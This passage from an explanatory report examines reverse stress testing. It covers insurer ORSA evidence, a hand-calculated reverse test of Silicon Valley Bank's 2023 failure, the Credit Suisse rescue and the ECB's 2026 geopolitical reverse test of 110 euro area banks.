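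An earlier study of the same American mandate, *Do Enterprise Risk Assessments Affect Tax Aggressiveness?* (Krupa, 2024), found a change in the opposite direction. Insurers became significantly less aggressive in avoiding tax, and Krupa, who was also one of the three researchers behind the misconduct study, concluded that managers had underestimated the dangers of tax avoidance. Together, the two results suggest that a compulsory assessment can change decisions. But their shared explanation, that managers had misjudged the risk, is hard to refute because any increase in caution can be attributed to earlier underestimation and any decrease to overestimation. Neither study directly measured what managers believed before and after.

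Share prices are a more indirect measure. Eastman and Xu (2021), in *Market reactions to enterprise risk management adoption, incorporation by rating agencies*, studied firms that began to manage risk across the whole company, which the ORSA now requires. Investors reacted badly to firms that did so before 2005 and well to firms that did so afterwards. The rating agency Standard & Poor's published criteria in 2005 that took this kind of risk management into account, so investors may have welcomed a better credit rating rather than better decisions.

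The history of one firm could show more directly how an assessment leads to a decision. To prove that an insurer bought reinsurance because of its ORSA, an outsider would need to see the board's earlier plan, the assessment and the decision that followed, and would need some reason to think the board would not have bought the reinsurance anyway. Firms have little reason to publish such records. American ORSA reports are confidential, and a bank could frighten its depositors by announcing that it had dropped a business because that business might have made the bank fail.

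### Why failure rates cannot settle the question soon

Insurers fail so rarely that even a large benefit would be hard to see. Suppose that 1 insurer in 200 fails each year without an ORSA, and that the ORSA halves this rate. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, needs this many yearly observations of insurers with an ORSA, and as many again without one:

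7.84 × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.0025 × 0.9975) / (0.005 − 0.0025)² ≈ 9,400

Hills and colleagues had 1,254 insurers in total. If the ORSA prevented only a fifth of failures, a researcher would need about 70,000 insurers in each group to detect the effect. The true requirement is higher because failures tend to cluster in crises and so are not independent. Europe has many more insurers, but almost all have had to run an ORSA since 2016, and the few outside the regime are very small.

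The failure of a company with a risk programme also does not show whether such programmes change what firms do. American International Group (AIG), which the US government rescued in 2008, had disclosed a formal risk management programme before the ORSA existed. According to Hills and colleagues, the NAIC still used AIG's losses in the crisis as a main example of why insurers needed stricter requirements. AIG's programme may have been badly run, or it may have been sound but had no influence on the people who took the risks.

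### Paper exercise or board discussion

Sceptics regard these assessments as paperwork. A practitioner writing in Carrier Management (2026) describes senior insurance executives who approach the ORSA reluctantly and feel overwhelmed by writing the report for regulators. He thinks they forget that the assessment is supposed to be their own. Insurers were more hopeful before they had to do it. Risk.net's *US insurers expect less benefit from Orsa than European firms* reports an older survey in which almost 90% of insurers worldwide expected the ORSA or a similar assessment to benefit them, though many were struggling to put it into practice.

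The American Insurance Association, a trade body, shared the sceptics' worry when 21 insurers volunteered for the second American trial of the ORSA. Risk.net's *AIA cautions NAIC on US Orsa guidance* quotes its warning against a "check-box" exercise. To avoid this, the association wanted less prescriptive requirements. Such requirements would help insurers that take the ORSA seriously but would also let reluctant ones do less.

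Sceptics can also argue that a firm may choose a reverse stress test scenario so remote that its board can safely do nothing. Nobody knows how often firms do this, because finding out would require reading many confidential tests and judging their scenarios.

Defenders reply that the exercises are valuable mainly for the discussion they prompt on the board. A director who learns that most of the insurer's customers come from one bank may ask better questions for years, even if the board takes no decision that day. This is plausible, but it makes EIOPA's findings more damaging, since supervisors often found the board's involvement lacking.

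Defenders also point out that an averted failure leaves no trace. But an ORSA can save an insurer only if somebody acts on it, for example by holding more capital, buying different reinsurance or giving up a line of business, and the insurer's accounts and contracts would show such a change. The sceptics seem to be right about many early ORSAs in Europe. Despite their weaknesses, the American studies count against the stronger claim that nobody changes anything because of an ORSA.

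### The data that would decide between them

Supervisors already hold most of the evidence. They could take several years of ORSAs and reverse stress tests, list every action each recommended, and check whether the firm then took it. They would also have to check the business plan from before each assessment and exclude actions the board had already decided on.

A better American comparison would use insurers just above and just below the $500 million threshold, since an insurer with $520 million of premium has much more in common with one at $480 million than with one at $50 million. There may be too few of them for a precise answer, and some may keep their premium below the threshold to avoid the rule.

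The PRA could also run an experiment with the small UK deposit takers that now need a reverse test only every two years. If it chose at random which firms tested in odd years and which in even years, it could compare how the two groups changed their capital, funding and lending plans in the year after a test. The effect of a single test might be small, but apart from the timing of their tests, the groups would differ only by chance.

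Supervisors could test whether firms choose remote scenarios by removing the firms' names from a large set of reverse tests and asking outside experts to judge how likely each scenario was. They could also check whether the last reverse test by each firm that later failed had included the actual cause. They would have to make the same check on similar firms that survived, because a long enough list of scenarios will include almost any cause of failure. For a few of the banks that failed in 2023, investigators published detailed accounts of what managers and supervisors knew beforehand.

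## Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), based in California, failed on 10 March 2023, two days after it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and planned to issue new shares. The Federal Reserve (2023), the US central bank and one of SVB's supervisors, published a review on 28 April that called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement". SVB's published figures are detailed enough for a reverse stress test by hand, and the review describes how managers responded to the warnings they already had.

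### One industry's deposits in long-dated bonds

SVB's main customers were technology and life-science start-ups backed by venture capital. Investors put unusually large sums into such companies in 2021, and the companies deposited the money at SVB. According to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, the group's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the whole banking industry. They stood at about $212 billion at the end of 2022.

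| | SVB | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deposits without insurance | 94% | 41% |
| Bonds and other securities as a share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Share of securities held to maturity | 78% | 42% |
| CET1 ratio | 12% | 10% |

A supervisor who looked only at the last row would have thought SVB safer than its peers.

SVB invested much of the new money in mortgage bonds issued by the US government or its agencies, most with at least ten years to run. These bonds carry little risk of default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. A bank that intends to hold a bond to maturity can keep it in its accounts at cost, even if its market price falls. If the bank sells some of the bonds it holds this way, it must generally revalue all of them at market prices.

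Interest rates rose quickly in 2022, and venture capital investment fell sharply in the second half of the year. SVB's customers raised less money and withdrew more of their deposits to pay expenses. The bank was therefore losing deposits while the bonds it might have to sell were losing value.

### The run

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds for an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Another Californian bank, Silvergate, announced the same day that it would close. Depositors took SVB's plan as a sign of distress. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and by the end of the day the bank's cash balance was about minus $958 million, according to Senate testimony by Hewlett (2023), the head of California's financial regulator. SVB expected depositors to withdraw more than $100 billion on 10 March. The regulator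 closed the bank that morning.

The two amounts add up to at least $140 billion, or about four-fifths of the roughly $174 billion of deposits the group held at the end of 2022. SVB was exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio, but the Federal Reserve later estimated that the bank's ratio would have been 83% in February 2023. That would have left it about $14 billion short of the full requirement, an amount equal to about a tenth of the withdrawals.

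### A reverse test by hand

Suppose SVB's board had started from the outcome of a bond loss large enough to use up the bank's equity. It would have needed to know how much value its bonds lose when interest rates rise. A bond's duration, measured in years, is roughly the percentage of its value it loses for each percentage point that rates rise.

The bonds held to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years. Their cost in the bank's 2022 annual report was $91.3 billion, according to BTW Media. The Federal Reserve's ratios give almost the same figure, since 55% of $212 billion is $117 billion, and 78% of that is $91 billion. The remaining bonds, which the bank classed as available for sale, had a market value of $26.1 billion, and the calculation assumes they had a duration of 3.6 years.

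| Bonds | Amount ($ billion) | Duration (years) | Loss per percentage point ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held to maturity | 91.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Available for sale | 26.1 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **117.4** | | **6.6** |

With equity of about $16 billion, the breaking rise in rates is:

16 / 6.6 ≈ 2.4 percentage points

A rise in interest rates of 2.1 percentage points is enough to wipe out the bank's CET1 capital of $13.7 billion. The assumed duration of the second group of bonds has little effect on the results. If it were 2 years, a rise of 2.6 points would wipe out the bank's equity.

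By the end of 2022 this scenario had become real. The bonds held to maturity were worth about $76.2 billion, $15.1 billion less than they had cost. Subtracting that loss from the $16 billion of equity, which already reflected losses on the other bonds, would have left less than $1 billion.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is the value of cheap deposits. When rates rise, a bank gains from depositors who stay and accept little or no interest. Suppose $70 billion of SVB's deposits would have stayed for five years without earning interest. After a rise of 2.5 percentage points, the bank would have saved $1.75 billion a year compared with borrowing at market rates, or about $8.8 billion in total, which is more than half of its equity. A banker could therefore argue that SVB was still solvent.

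But the bank would have lost that benefit if the depositors left, and 94% of deposits were uninsured. The bank was also more likely to lose deposits when rates were high, because higher rates had helped reduce the flow of venture capital to its customers. A full reverse test would have combined the rise in rates with withdrawals. Loans made up 35% of SVB's assets and securities 55%, so cash and everything else came to at most $21 billion. With that and its $26 billion of available-for-sale bonds, the bank could have raised at most $47 billion before it had to sell held-to-maturity bonds or borrow more. Withdrawals of about a quarter of its deposits would have used that up.

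The calculation also ignores tax. If tax relief covered about a quarter of the loss, as it did for the bonds available for sale, the breaking rise would be 3.3 points instead of 2.4, but a failing bank may have no profits against which to claim the relief. Duration also lengthens when rates rise, because households refinance their mortgages less often and mortgage bonds take longer to repay, so a test in 2021 would probably have used a shorter duration. With 4 years instead of 6.2 for the bonds held to maturity, the breaking rise is 3.5 points.

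The scenario remains plausible after these corrections. From late 2021, a rise of 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points would have returned the ten-year US government bond yield to roughly its 2007 level. The board could have identified the scenario without a sophisticated model, using the bank's equity, its share of uninsured deposits, and the size and duration of its bond portfolio, all of which the bank knew.

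### What the bank did with bad results

SVB's own measures had shown part of the danger for years. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had breached its long-term limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with a breach by changing the model's assumptions about deposit duration.

This change could greatly alter the measured risk. A model treats a deposit that will stay for years at a low rate as cheap long-term funding, which becomes more valuable as rates rise. If SVB had assumed a duration of two years for its $174 billion of deposits, the model would have shown the deposits gaining $3.5 billion from a one-point rise in rates and the bank losing a net $3.1 billion. With an assumed duration of four years, it would have shown the deposits gaining $7 billion and the bank making a net $0.4 billion. These durations are illustrative,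 but they show how a bank can remove a breach by changing an assumption instead of selling bonds.

Managers also removed hedges that would have offset some of the losses as rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, they were focused on short-run profits and on protecting the bank against a fall in rates.

From the third quarter of 2022, SVB had to run its own liquidity stress tests every quarter and hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress. It failed these tests repeatedly from July 2022, and managers responded in part by adopting milder assumptions. They did not give the full board adequate information about the bank's risks.

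In August 2021 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2021) examined how SVB managed liquidity and concluded, among other things, that the scenarios in these tests did not adequately cover risks from the market and from the bank's own business. The examination led to six formal findings that November, including weak plans for raising cash in an emergency. When the bank failed in March 2023, all six findings were still open, and it had only partly fixed its inability to turn enough of its liquid assets into cash.

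On 1 December 2022 SVB's supervisors sent senior officials a memo on how the bank would cope with a recession. They noted that customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5% of the money they kept with SVB or through it, and that the bank might have to sell bonds at a loss if withdrawals continued. According to the Federal Reserve's account of the memo, the supervisors expected large charges against earnings. They had identified the sequence of events that led to the bank's failure three months later, but treated it as a threat to profits.

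### What US guidance asked of the bank

The main US text on reverse stress testing is *Supervisory Guidance on Stress Testing for Banking Organizations* (Federal Register, 2012), which the three federal banking agencies issued that May for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The agencies told banks to consider four approaches, including reverse stress testing. Under the guidance, a bank should start with the most damaging and most imminent scenarios, then look for blind spots.

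Three respondents to the draft doubted that such extreme scenarios would be useful. The agencies replied that the test helps a bank see how several events could together threaten its survival, even if it could manage each one alone. SVB's combination of bond losses and withdrawals fits that description well. The agencies also wanted banks to explore liquidity stress in which a bank's capital exceeded the minimum but markets or counterparties doubted its viability.

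Unlike the British rule, the guidance lets a bank set aside how likely its failure is. This prevents directors from dismissing a scenario as too unlikely before they have examined it, but it also gives them no point at which they must act. A 2.4-point rise in interest rates was a serious warning for SVB because it was so plausible.

The guidance applied to SVB but did not bind it as a rule would. The agencies said they might cite a bank's decision not to follow the guidance as evidence of "unsafe and unsound practices", which can lead to enforcement action. In 2021, however, the Federal Reserve confirmed in a formal rule that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law.

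Examiners assessed SVB against the guidance that autumn. They found its liquidity practices below the standard but its capital planning satisfactory, even though a rise in interest rates threatened both its liquidity and its capital. They used the guidance again in 2022, in a limited review that the Federal Reserve (2022) focused on internal audit and on how the bank projected loan losses under stress. In its account of this supervision, the Federal Reserve does not mention whether SVB had ever run a reverse stress test.

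SVB failed in 2023, before its first compulsory forward stress test by the Federal Reserve, which was due in 2024. The bank had to run its own annual stress tests from 2014 to 2018, but Congress then relaxed the law. Under the old rules, the Federal Reserve would have first tested SVB in 2020. An earlier test might still have missed the danger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that yields on government bonds would fall, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. With a reverse test, the bank would have identified a rise in rates as a threat, whatever economists were forecasting.

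SVB's British subsidiary was subject to the PRA's binding rule on reverse stress tests. It also faced a run that weekend, and the Bank of England sold it to HSBC for £1 on 13 March. The case is weak evidence of how well the rule works, because the business had been a separate subsidiary only since August 2022 and the most obvious scenario that could break it was the collapse of its American parent, which it could prepare for but not prevent.

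### Whether another test would have helped

On one reading, a test starting from failure would have exposed a combination of weaknesses that nobody had fully recognised. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, found that SVB's directors and senior managers had not appreciated the significance of its multiple layers of risk. Outsiders missed it too. Of the 24 share analysts in the Federal Reserve's count, 12 recommended buying SVB's shares a week before the run, 11 recommended holding them and one recommended selling. *SVB Financial Group (SIVB)* (2023), a University of Iowa report dated 8 March, identified both the falling value of the bonds and the reliance on start-ups, and recommended selling, but forecast a fall of only 19.5% in the share price. The report worked forward from the bank's problems to lower profits, whereas starting from failure would have required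 considering what would happen if the customers left.

The other reading is that people knew about the weakness and ignored it, so another exercise would have changed nothing. Kupiec (2023), in Senate testimony, argued that SVB's condition was obvious from its public regulatory reports without any stress test. Managers who lengthened the assumed life of deposits to remove a breach could have used the same assumption in a reverse test. They could also have dismissed a loss of four-fifths of deposits in two days as implausible, since no bank had seen such a fast run.

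SVB's managers changed assumptions and removed hedges, which strongly suggests that a reverse stress test left to them would have achieved little. The evidence is weaker for a test shown to the directors, who were poorly informed. A breached limit or a shortfall in a 30-day test is also easier to treat as a technical problem than a page showing that the bank fails if rates rise by 2.4 percentage points and depositors withdraw a quarter of their money. Under the British rule, the board or senior managers would have had to approve such a page every year. Even so, SVB's supervisors had most of the same facts in December 2022 and were still drafting an enforcement agreement when the bank failed.

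The date of the test would have mattered as much as its quality. In November 2021, when SVB's share price peaked, the bank could have raised capital on good terms, bought shorter bonds with new deposits and kept its hedges. A year later, selling bonds it had classified as held to maturity would have forced it to recognise losses on all the bonds in that category. Its attempt to repair its finances in March 2023 helped to start the run. A reverse stress test in late 2022 would therefore have had to treat the bank's own management actions as a possible cause of failure.

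### What US supervisors have done since

In his letter introducing the April 2023 review, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, listed multiple scenarios in stress testing among the improvements already under way. In 2024 the Federal Reserve ran four exploratory scenarios alongside its main test but did not use their results to set capital requirements. In two of them, large banks suddenly had to pay much more interest on a large share of their deposits.

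These are still forward tests. A scenario with rising rates and expensive deposits would have been a good test for SVB, but supervisors wrote it after SVB had failed, and the next bank to fail may have a different weakness. Using several scenarios makes it more likely that one will expose that weakness, but it does not require the bank to look for the weakness itself.

The 2012 guidance remains the main US text on reverse tests. On 23 June 2025, the Federal Reserve announced that reputational risk would no longer be part of its bank examinations, and it has added a notice saying so to its page for the guidance. In the agencies' example of a reverse test, the bank fails through a combination of unemployment, market losses and a fraud that damages its reputation. Banks can still include a loss of reputation in their scenarios, but examiners now have less reason to ask about it.

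## Credit Suisse, 2023

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two big international banks, agreed to a takeover by its rival UBS on 19 March 2023, nine days after SVB closed. No other global systemically important bank had come so close to resolution, according to the Expert Group on Banking Stability, a panel that reviewed the Swiss rules for such banks. Yet Credit Suisse met its capital requirements throughout. Its CET1 ratio was 14.1% at the end of 2022 and had hardly moved by mid-March, according to *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), a report by the Swiss supervisor, FINMA.

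### Two runs

In the third quarter of 2022 the bank held CHF 227 billion of liquid assets on average, and its LCR was 192%. Its clients had about CHF 370 billion on deposit. On 1 October rumours spread on social media that a large international investment bank was about to collapse, and many people assumed it was Credit Suisse.

| Period | Deposits withdrawn (CHF billion) |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 92 |
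| November and December 2022 | 46 |
| 13 March 2023 | 1.6 |
| 14 March | 2.7 |
| 15 March | 13.2 |
| 16 March | 17.1 |
| 17 March | 10.1 |

The LCR calculation had allowed for deposit outflows of CHF 91 billion over 30 days, almost exactly what the bank lost in October. But wealthy clients with large deposits left much faster than assumed, and the withdrawals continued after the 30 days. The investment bank lost 81% of its deposits in the quarter, while the outflow in Switzerland was 24%.

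The group stayed within its liquidity requirements partly because FINMA relaxed them. FINMA had required an LCR of 150% since the Covid pandemic, but in October it accepted 100% plus a buffer of CHF 25 billion. Some of the group's companies fell below their own requirements even so.

In five days in March the bank lost another CHF 44.7 billion, about a fifth of the deposits it still had at the end of 2022. This time Swiss households and companies were withdrawing money too. The Swiss National Bank (SNB), the country's central bank, lent CHF 48 billion on 16 March and CHF 20 billion the next day. Without the second loan, Credit Suisse would have been insolvent by midday. On Sunday 19 March its treasury staff estimated that it needed about CHF 100 billion in cash to open safely on Monday.

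Under the rescue package, the SNB offered up to CHF 250 billion of liquidity, of which the state guaranteed 100 billion. The state also agreed to bear up to CHF 9 billion of losses on a portfolio of hard-to-value assets, once UBS had borne the first 5 billion. Credit Suisse wrote off CHF 16.5 billion of Additional Tier 1 bonds, debt that absorbs losses when the state has to step in. Its shareholders kept their shares, which were worth about CHF 0.80 each when the merger took effect on 12 June, down from CHF 2.76 at the end of 2022.

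### Why clients had lost confidence

In March 2021, Credit Suisse closed four funds that it managed with the finance firm Greensill Capital and that held about $10 billion of its clients' money. Later that month, the investment firm Archegos collapsed, and Credit Suisse lost $5 billion, more than any other bank involved. Earlier scandals included loans to Mozambique and the surveillance of its own executives. Since 2010, the bank had paid about CHF 15 billion in fines and settlements.

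Credit Suisse's managers announced plans to shrink the volatile investment bank in 2015, 2020, 2021 and 2022, but never carried them out consistently. The bank changed both its chair and its chief executive twice between 2020 and 2022. By the last quarter of 2022, 11 of the 13 executive board members were new. Between 2011 and 2022 the bank raised more than CHF 20 billion from investors on six occasions, largely to pay for losses and changes of strategy.

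The bank survived each of these events. Even after Archegos it ended 2021 with a CET1 ratio of 14.4%, so a stress test of any one scandal would probably have shown that it could absorb the loss. Capital ratios did not measure the accumulating damage to its reputation, but investors took it into account. At the end of 2022 the stock market valued the bank at CHF 11 billion, a quarter of its book value.

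### Failure under the British definition

If its risk-weighted assets had stayed the same, Credit Suisse would have had to lose about two-thirds of its CET1 capital to reach the international minimum ratio of 4.5%. A reverse stress test that defined failure as reaching that ratio would have searched for a loss of this size, but the bank failed without one.

The UK rule defines failure as a loss of market confidence, and both of the FSA's examples of this happened to Credit Suisse within three days. On 15 March 2023, the media reported that its largest shareholder, the Saudi National Bank, had ruled out investing more, and the share price fell 30%. Counterparties withdrew on 17 March, when Euroclear, which settles securities trades, stopped using Credit Suisse as a correspondent bank for Swiss francs, and the bank lost access to the foreign exchange market.

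A board that adopted this definition would still have had to estimate how large a run the bank could survive. The bank needed rescuing after losing about half of its deposits, although its CHF 227 billion of liquid assets nominally covered 61% of them. It was also losing short-term funding that it could not renew, and its counterparties wanted more collateral. FINMA adds that the cash held by the parent bank, which settled the group's payments, mattered more for survival than the LCR did. A reverse test of the group as a whole would therefore have overestimated the run it could survive.

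### What exercises the bank had

FINMA describes several exercises, which started from an adverse scenario or a planned remedy rather than from the bank's failure. The case therefore does not show how well a reverse stress test would have worked. The British rule applies to banks established in the UK, where the group had subsidiaries, not to a Swiss parent bank.

The first exercise was FINMA's loss potential analysis, which projected earnings and capital over several years of economic stress. Based on the results, FINMA set the bank a target of 18.2% for its Tier 1 ratio (a wider measure of capital than CET1) and later raised it to 20%. The bank missed the higher target in 2022. FINMA now thinks the analysis used too few scenarios and gave too little weight to managers' strategic mistakes. The SNB's stress scenarios also assumed an economic shock, but the crisis came from repeated incidents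 at the bank itself, according to The Swiss Times' *SNB* (2023).

The bank also had to forecast its cash under stress. It needed several weeks to estimate how a rating downgrade would affect its liquidity. It regularly underestimated withdrawals and overestimated how much its own measures would help.

FINMA had approved Credit Suisse's recovery plan. When managers tried to use it in 2022, the prices it assumed for parts of the business were far above what buyers would pay, and managers refused to sell businesses that were central to their strategy. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) records that managers also decided three times between October and December against borrowing from the SNB's emergency facility, partly because they feared that the news would alarm clients. A plan can therefore include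 a management action that would work only if clients did not learn of it.

Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that FINMA had given Credit Suisse full marks for its resolution planning only months before the bank's rescue.

The supervisor, FINMA, came closest to starting from failure. In the summer of 2022 it told the bank to prepare in case the market rejected the bank's new strategy or the bank failed to raise capital. It later demanded preparations for an emergency sale of the whole group, including a data room for buyers, which the bank set up only after repeated pressure. In November, Swiss, American and British authorities spent a weekend working through a valuation of the bank in resolution.

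These preparations made Credit Suisse's end more orderly, though they did not save the bank. UBS agreed to the takeover within five days, and FINMA believes the bank's books could hardly have been examined in that time without the earlier work. FINMA is judging its own performance, but the Parliamentary Investigation Committee also found the November exercise useful.

### Four explanations

The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) held the bank's board and executives responsible for the loss of confidence, because they had defied FINMA's interventions for years. It found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. If bad governance was the main cause, a reverse stress test would have had to include the bank's own leadership as a likely reason for its failure. Directors who must approve the test are unlikely to write that down, so someone outside management would have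 to propose it.

A second explanation is that FINMA lacked the power to make the bank change. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and listed 382 points for action, of which it rated 113 as high-risk or critical. It could not impose fines, and it could publish its enforcement cases only in exceptional circumstances. It could issue formal rulings, but the Parliamentary Investigation Committee noted that FINMA repeated some requests for years and very rarely turned them into rulings. Even a good reverse stress test might therefore have added another point for action without changing the bank.

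The third explanation concerns the capital of the parent bank, Credit Suisse AG, which owned the foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a parent bank has capital of 20 and risk-weighted assets of 200, a capital ratio of 10%. Its accounts show one subsidiary at 30 and another at 10, but each is now worth 20. If the parent values them separately, it must write down the first by 10 and cannot write up the second, so its ratio falls to 5%. If it values them together, their combined value still matches the 40 in its accounts, so it needs no write-down and the ratio stays at 10%.

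FINMA let Credit Suisse use the second method in calculating its regulatory capital, a concession known as the regulatory filter. In 2017 FINMA expected the filter to be worth about CHF 8 billion, but at the end of 2019 it was worth CHF 15.3 billion. The parent's reported CET1 ratio fell to 9.7% in the third quarter of 2022. Without the filter it would have been about 5%, far below the minimum, according to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee. The committee concluded that the filter had hidden the parent's true condition and let the bank avoid raising capital when doing so might have been easier.

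The weakness also made the bank harder to repair. Shrinking the investment bank reduced the value of the subsidiaries that ran it, and therefore the parent's capital. In a failure-first analysis, the board could have calculated how far the subsidiaries' value could fall before the parent broke its minimum capital requirement, first with the filter and then without it. It would have learned that its main plan for restoring confidence might use up the capital the plan required. FINMA accepts that the parent's capital limited the bank's options, but does not regard it as the cause of the crisis of confidence.

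The fourth explanation is the speed of the withdrawals. Clients gave their instructions online or by telephone, and the bank could not keep up. Speed explains the last week better than it explains the failure, because more than five months passed between the October rumours and the rescue. In that time the bank raised CHF 4 billion of new capital, and it could have done more to prepare collateral for central bank loans. SVB had only two days between its announcement and its closure.

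These explanations are compatible. Years of bad governance had destroyed trust, and the parent's weak capital made it harder to win back. The final run was so fast that the authorities had only a weekend to act. Stronger powers might have forced earlier changes, but the evidence is weaker, since nobody knows how the bank would have responded to fines.

### What Switzerland changed

From January 2024, special requirements in a revised liquidity ordinance oblige systemically important banks to hold liquid assets against risks that the LCR leaves out, such as payments due within the day and the cash needed during a restructuring. FINMA said it would add new bank-run scenarios focused on wealthy clients with large deposits, and examine whether the measures in recovery plans could work in practice. It also asked for powers to fine banks and to hold individual senior managers responsible.

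The most important tool Switzerland lacked in March 2023 was a public liquidity backstop, under which the state guarantees central bank loans to a bank that has run out of collateral. Other financial centres had one, and FINMA and the SNB had wanted one since at least 2018. The government had to create it by emergency decree on 16 March. The bill to make it permanent was still before parliament when the Parliamentary Investigation Committee reported in December 2024. The committee also wanted limits on concessions such as the regulatory filter, and power for the SNB to make banks prepare for emergency loans. The Federal Council (2024), Switzerland's government, replied that the inquiry largely confirmed the measures the Council already had in mind.

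### One scenario to compute, one to judge

SVB's board could have used figures it already had to calculate the rise in interest rates that would break the bank. It would have needed judgement only at the next step, to predict whether depositors would stay.

For Credit Suisse, that judgement was most of the problem. The board could have calculated roughly how large a run, or how large a fall in its subsidiaries' value, the bank could survive, but not which news would start a run. Supervisors feared that the rating downgrades of early November 2022 would drive clients away, but withdrawals did not surge. Clients also stayed calm in February 2023, when the bank announced a loss of CHF 7.3 billion for 2022. The rumours in October had caused far larger withdrawals than either event.

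A model of past losses would have helped little, because the size of a loss was a poor guide to how clients would react. The board would have learned more by assuming that confidence had already gone, whatever the reason, and working out how much cash the parent bank would need, how soon, and who would still lend to it.

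## The ECB's reverse stress test of 110 banks, 2026

Firms normally keep their reverse stress tests confidential. In 2026 the ECB asked 110 euro area banks to each run one on geopolitical risk, and on 31 July it published the combined results.

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, told European lawmakers about the plan a year earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB Stress Test to Ask Banks Which Geopolitical Risks Would Hurt* (2025). That November, the ECB called the likelihood of extreme, low-probability events "unprecedentedly high", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Europe's Banks Face 'Unprecedentedly High' Risk of Shocks, ECB Warns* (2025).

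### One loss for every bank

The ECB set the outcome, a fall in the CET1 ratio of at least 300 basis points, and about a fifth of the banks chose a larger one. Each bank then wrote the scenario it considered most relevant to itself and used its own models to calculate the damage. It had to consider three channels:

- **Financial markets:** investors become nervous and avoid risk.
- **The real economy:** trade, energy and raw materials are disrupted.
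- **Safety and security:** conflict, cyberattacks and other hostile acts do direct damage.

Each bank also estimated what the scenario would do to its liquidity, listed the operational problems it might cause, and described its management actions. It could assume central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would offer support they had not already approved.

The ECB chose 300 basis points by looking at the years in the last 15 to 20 when a country's banking sector lost capital. It found a median fall of about 225 to 250 basis points in those years, and considered 300 conservative but not excessively severe. However, half of the falls were at least as large as the median, and national figures do not show how much worse some banks did than others in the same country. The risk consultant van Wiggen (2026) also pointed out in *How do you break a bank?* that capital rules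 have changed greatly over the period, so a fall of 250 basis points in 2009 is not quite comparable to one today.

A bank could take a loss of this size without failing. It would leave the invented bank from the first section at 9%, twice the international minimum. The ECB's requirements and guidance are higher, at 11.2% overall for 2026 according to Becker (2026), in *EZB*, but a bank that started at 15% would still be above them. Unlike the UK test, the ECB's test measured the 300 points before any management action, so a bank could still act to recover part of the loss.

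The exercise also replaced the reverse test that banks would otherwise have submitted with their 2026 ICAAP. This saved them work, but a bank could then complete that year's ICAAP without showing the ECB how it might fail.

The ECB fixed the loss in advance, so banks could not pass or fail based on how much they lost. The headline of MLex's *Euro-area banks pass geopolitical scenario test but weaknesses remain* (2026) is therefore misleading. For the same reason, the ECB did not use the results to change its Pillar 2 guidance, the extra capital it recommends banks hold as a cushion against stress, though it does use the EU-wide forward tests for that purpose. Banks' capital ratios fell by 3.7 percentage points in the 2025 forward test, according to Berges and Morales (2025), but the ECB warns against comparing that figure with the 300 basis points set for the reverse test because the methods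 are so different.

The ECB may still take weaknesses in a bank's work into account when it assesses the bank's governance, and this could affect the bank's binding Pillar 2 requirement.

### Wars, energy and cyberattacks

Banks could combine up to five triggers. The most common were military conflict, disrupted supply chains and energy supplies, sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter of banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and many others named an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade dispute between China and the United States, or tension around Taiwan.

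The consultancy KPMG (2026) reported that most banks had chosen a scenario well before fighting broke out in the Gulf in late February 2026. In June, Pielichata (2026) reported in *Crisis?* that some had concentrated mainly on tariffs. The ECB had not asked for a forecast, so these choices do not seriously count against the test. KPMG also noted that many banks had modelled a sharp rise in energy prices, whatever event they thought would cause it. Banks that had worked out which borrowers could not survive high energy prices had learned something useful about the Gulf war, even if they had not predicted it.

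The war disrupted supplies not only of energy but also of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, which many factories and farms need. According to KPMG, few banks had enough data on their borrowers to work out which would be hit.

Most of the capital loss came from borrowers who could not repay or from lower net interest income, the difference between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays for funding. Lower net interest income mattered most in scenarios with falling interest rates. Banks with large trading businesses also lost fees and trading income. Loan losses were heaviest in sectors exposed to trade and energy, such as farming, construction, manufacturing and transport.

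Cyberattacks were the main operational problem the banks listed. Of the 110 banks, 86 named them and 57 put them first. Forty-four banks named the loss of services from outside suppliers. Some of the banks that did not list cyberattacks had included an attack on national infrastructure elsewhere in their scenario. The ECB excluded operational risks from the 300-point target, so a bank could name a cyberattack without calculating what it would cost. In *Through the looking glass*, the security writer Leung (2026) thought many banks would struggle to calculate this.

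### Safe bank or insensitive model

Banks needed very different shocks to reach the same loss. The ECB compared each bank's assumptions about growth, unemployment, inflation and property prices with the record in its home country, and found that their severity varied widely. It suggested that a bank might need an implausibly severe shock either because its risk is low or because its models react too little when conditions get worse.

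Suppose two banks both report that GDP would have to fall by 12% to lower their capital ratios by 300 basis points. One lends cautiously, and its model is accurate. The other has riskier borrowers, but its staff built the model on data from calm years, when few borrowers defaulted.

| | Cautious lender | Bank with the poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per 1% fall in GDP, according to the model | 25 basis points | 25 basis points |
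| True loss per 1% fall in GDP | 25 basis points | 75 basis points |
| Fall in GDP that the bank reports | 12% | 12% |
| Fall in GDP that would really cost it 300 basis points | 12% | 4% |
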